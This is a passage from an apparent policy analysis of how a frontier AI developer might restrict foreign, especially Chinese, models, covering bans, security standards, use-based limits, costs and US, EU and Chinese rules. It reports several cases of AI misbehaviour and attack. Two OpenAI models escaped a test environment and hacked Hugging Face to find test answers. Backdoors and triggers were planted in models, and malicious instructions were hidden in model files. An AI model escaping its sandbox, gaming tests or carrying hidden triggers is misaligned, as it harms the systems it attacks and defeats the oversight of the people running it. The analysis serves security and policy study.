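| Some Chinese models write less secure code on political topics | Outside research | Anyone, though the testers left out important details |
| American firms sell Chinese labs about $500 million of training data a year | A Forbes report, which the committees do not present as confirmed | Anyone can read the report, but not necessarily its sources |

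The committees also received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex. The evidence Bot Mutiny describes for the main findings is all unclassified, but its reporter read only about the first 20 pages of the report. Readers can't tell how much the briefings influenced the chairmen's conclusions. Evidence of a planted backdoor in the annex would change the argument considerably, but the public findings don't mention one.

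### Bans, common standards and open access

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to ban Chinese models, including open ones, from government devices and critical infrastructure, and to extend the ban to government contractors (FDD, 2025). Extending it to contractors could affect frontier developers, since some sell to the government. Mark Montgomery, an FDD expert, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security to save money up front. If he is right, leaving the choice of models to developers won't work.

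The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) also worries about dependence, arguing that widespread use of Chinese models gives Beijing leverage and spreads security flaws "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". CNAS's proposals, as The Washington Times (2026) reports them, include public risk assessments and more detailed security warnings, which are much milder than a ban.

The Trump administration has considered tougher measures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, officials discussed putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and drafted an order making American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they host. They paused these plans because of the likely effect on the market, then revived them after new Chinese releases. The Entity List restricts what listed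 companies can buy from the United States, so it would not by itself stop Northfield from running a model it had already downloaded. Liability for breaches would affect Northfield's decision to run the model much more directly.

A second group would set security standards for every model. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, argues that nobody could enforce a general ban, because dozens of sites offer copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. A ban could also catch thousands of modified models whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services. The article proposes several rules instead:

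- Sites that distribute models would document where each came from and scan for known signs of poisoning.
- AI services would tell customers where they process and store data.
- Models on American cloud platforms would have to pass minimum safety tests.

One of Fedasiuk's examples shows why someone needs to be responsible. In July 2025 the company Pillar Security reported a way to hide malicious instructions in a common type of model file, and Hugging Face declined to treat it as a security issue.

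These standards would help Northfield less than they might seem to. The safety tests would measure how well a model resists being tricked into helping criminals, but a model could pass them and still grade dishonestly. Fedasiuk accepts that no certificate can guarantee the absence of a backdoor, and that strict rules may push developers towards less regulated sites.

Others want to keep Chinese open-weight models available, and an incident in July 2026 gave them a good argument. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Uren reports that this helped the company work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead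 of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone.

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a ban on Chinese models would have taken a tool away from an American company under attack. Sherman accepts that these models could contain backdoors but wants policymakers to judge models by context.

The incident is a stronger argument for open weights than for Chinese models in particular. Hugging Face needed a capable model that no vendor could block, and an American open-weight model of equal quality would have worked too. Analysing an attack log gives a model little influence over later models, so Northfield could sensibly use GLM-5.2 for that job and still refuse to let it grade training answers.

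### Country of origin as a test

The best reason to consider a model's origin is the law its maker must obey. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". Fedasiuk notes that a single request to DeepSeek's hosted V3 model can contain up to 100,000 words, which might include a good part of a company's private code. Chinese authorities could then demand that code from DeepSeek.

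The same law is less of a threat to someone who runs a downloaded model, because the maker can't see their work or alter the copy. So a model's origin matters more if it is hosted than if it is open-weight. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) announced an investigation that covered both kinds, but the final report concentrates on open weights.

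A model's country of origin is a poor guide to the other sources of harm. Data poisoning and accidental misalignment can happen in any country, and a vendor's self-interest may be strongest when it competes directly with its customer. The clearest known case of a vendor deciding to give AI developers worse answers is Anthropic's silent safeguard in Fable 5, which a ban on Chinese models would not have excluded.

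The American government has power over developers too. Its export controls took Fable 5 offline for nineteen days. A company in London or Seoul that depends on American models faces a risk similar to the one American politicians see in Chinese models.

A model's country of origin can also be unclear. An American company built Composer 2 on a Chinese base model. Nvidia built its Llama-Nemotron models on an American base model but trained them partly on a Chinese model's worked solutions. If US agencies are right, some Chinese models were trained on Claude's outputs. A rule based on country therefore has to specify whether it applies to the origin of the company, the base model or the training data, and buyers often know only where the company is from.

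### Restricting by vendor

A vendor rule lets Northfield consider factors that a country rule leaves out, such as whether a company competes with Northfield or has previously hidden changes from customers. Alibaba's ban on Claude Code was a vendor rule.

But a strict rule that excluded both rivals' models and Chinese ones would force Northfield to do much of its work with weaker models. The strongest hosted models come from its rivals, and most of the strongest open-weight ones come from China. A vendor's name is also a poor guide to what its models were built from, so a ban on Moonshot's models might not have stopped Northfield from using Composer 2.

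### Restricting by use

The chairmen themselves supported a version of this in July, when they called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). Their final recommendations single out government work and critical infrastructure. A frontier developer also has to consider how much a model can influence later models.

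The ratings below follow from how each role works. Nobody has measured them.

| Role of the outside model | Influence over later models | A way to limit it | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base for fine-tuning | Very high, because the new model starts with whatever the base learned | Choose a base with public training data | All the later training |
| Grader | High, because its scores directly shape behaviour | Use it for only some kinds of question | Low for the next model, but the current one may need retraining |
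| Coding agent | High if it edits training code, low for most other code | Keep it out of training, testing and monitoring code | Usually low, apart from checking its old work |
| Source of training data | Depends largely on its share of the data | Cap that share | New data, and perhaps retraining |
| Code reviewer | Fairly low, because it can miss a flaw but not add one | Let it read files but not change them | Low |
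| Object of experiments | Indirect, through what researchers conclude | Repeat the experiment on an unrelated model | The cost of the experiment |
| Customer support assistant | Almost none, unless its conversations become training data | Keep those conversations out of training | Low to moderate |

Northfield could also leave an outside model in a powerful role and review its work, but this gets expensive quickly. Suppose that a trigger affects ten of the ten million answers its grader scores. If staff check 1% of the grades and spend five minutes on each, they will need about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work. The chance that their sample includes even one of the ten bad grades is

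1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%.

A second model could grade all ten million answers again, which would double the cost of grading if both models cost the same to run. But two graders often disagree even when both work as intended. If they differ on 5% of answers, the ten bad grades will be hidden among about 500,000 ordinary disagreements. Restricting which models can be graders may therefore be cheaper than checking their grades.

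Reviewing a coding agent's work is more practical because people can read the code, but it uses up some of the time the agent saves. If an agent saves an engineer six hours on a task and a careful review takes three, Northfield keeps half the saving. It makes sense to review the training program carefully and accept lighter checks on, say, an internal website.

Restricting models by use also has a weakness, because output produced for one use can end up in another. Meta worried that answers from outside coding tools might end up in its training data. Someone could also later decide to train on a support assistant's conversations. The restriction only works if the developer tracks where each model's output goes.

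### The price of a substitute

Northfield could replace its foreign grader with a domestic model. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that it presents as an American alternative to Chinese ones. The Rundown AI reports in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

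Whether Ergo is cheaper in practice depends on what a failure costs. Let *c* be the cost of running Opus on one task and *F* the cost of having a person fix a failed one. If "a tenth of the cost" applies to each task, the expected costs are

Opus: *c* + 0.15*F*

Ergo: 0.1*c* + 0.35*F*

Ergo is cheaper only when *F* is less than 4.5*c*. If Opus costs $4 a task, the limit is $18, which pays for very little of an engineer's time. So Ergo is cheaper when a computer can detect a failure and try again, but not when an engineer has to step in. The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure.

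Replacing a Chinese model with an American one removes the concern about Chinese law, but developers still need to test the replacement. AISLE planted its backdoor as easily in American models as in Chinese ones.

Congress may help improve the alternatives to Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. American and Chinese companies aren't the only possible suppliers, since the French company Mistral released the weights of a very large model, Large 4, in late October.

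### Binding rules in the United States, the European Union and China

The main US federal ban names a vendor. On July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, though the order only became public in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order exempts national security systems but includes "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". On a broad reading, that wording might even cover Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models.

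Private companies can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Several states also ban it on government devices. Moolenaar's proposed No Adversarial AI Act would go further and ban all AI models from "foreign adversary" countries from federal systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that the bill has exceptions for research and counterterrorism. Even if passed, the bill would not directly stop Northfield from training its own models with Qwen.

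The European Union regulates general-purpose models whatever country they come from. According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer in Europe could lose access to an outside model if the Commission acted against its provider, though these powers don't amount to a list of approved suppliers.

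China may itself restrict access to its models. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Uren expects Beijing to become less comfortable with open releases as the models get better at hacking, because anyone can remove their safeguards.

On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and would make licensing simpler for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Under the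 proposed controls, the maker of Northfield's grader might need a licence to release its next version.
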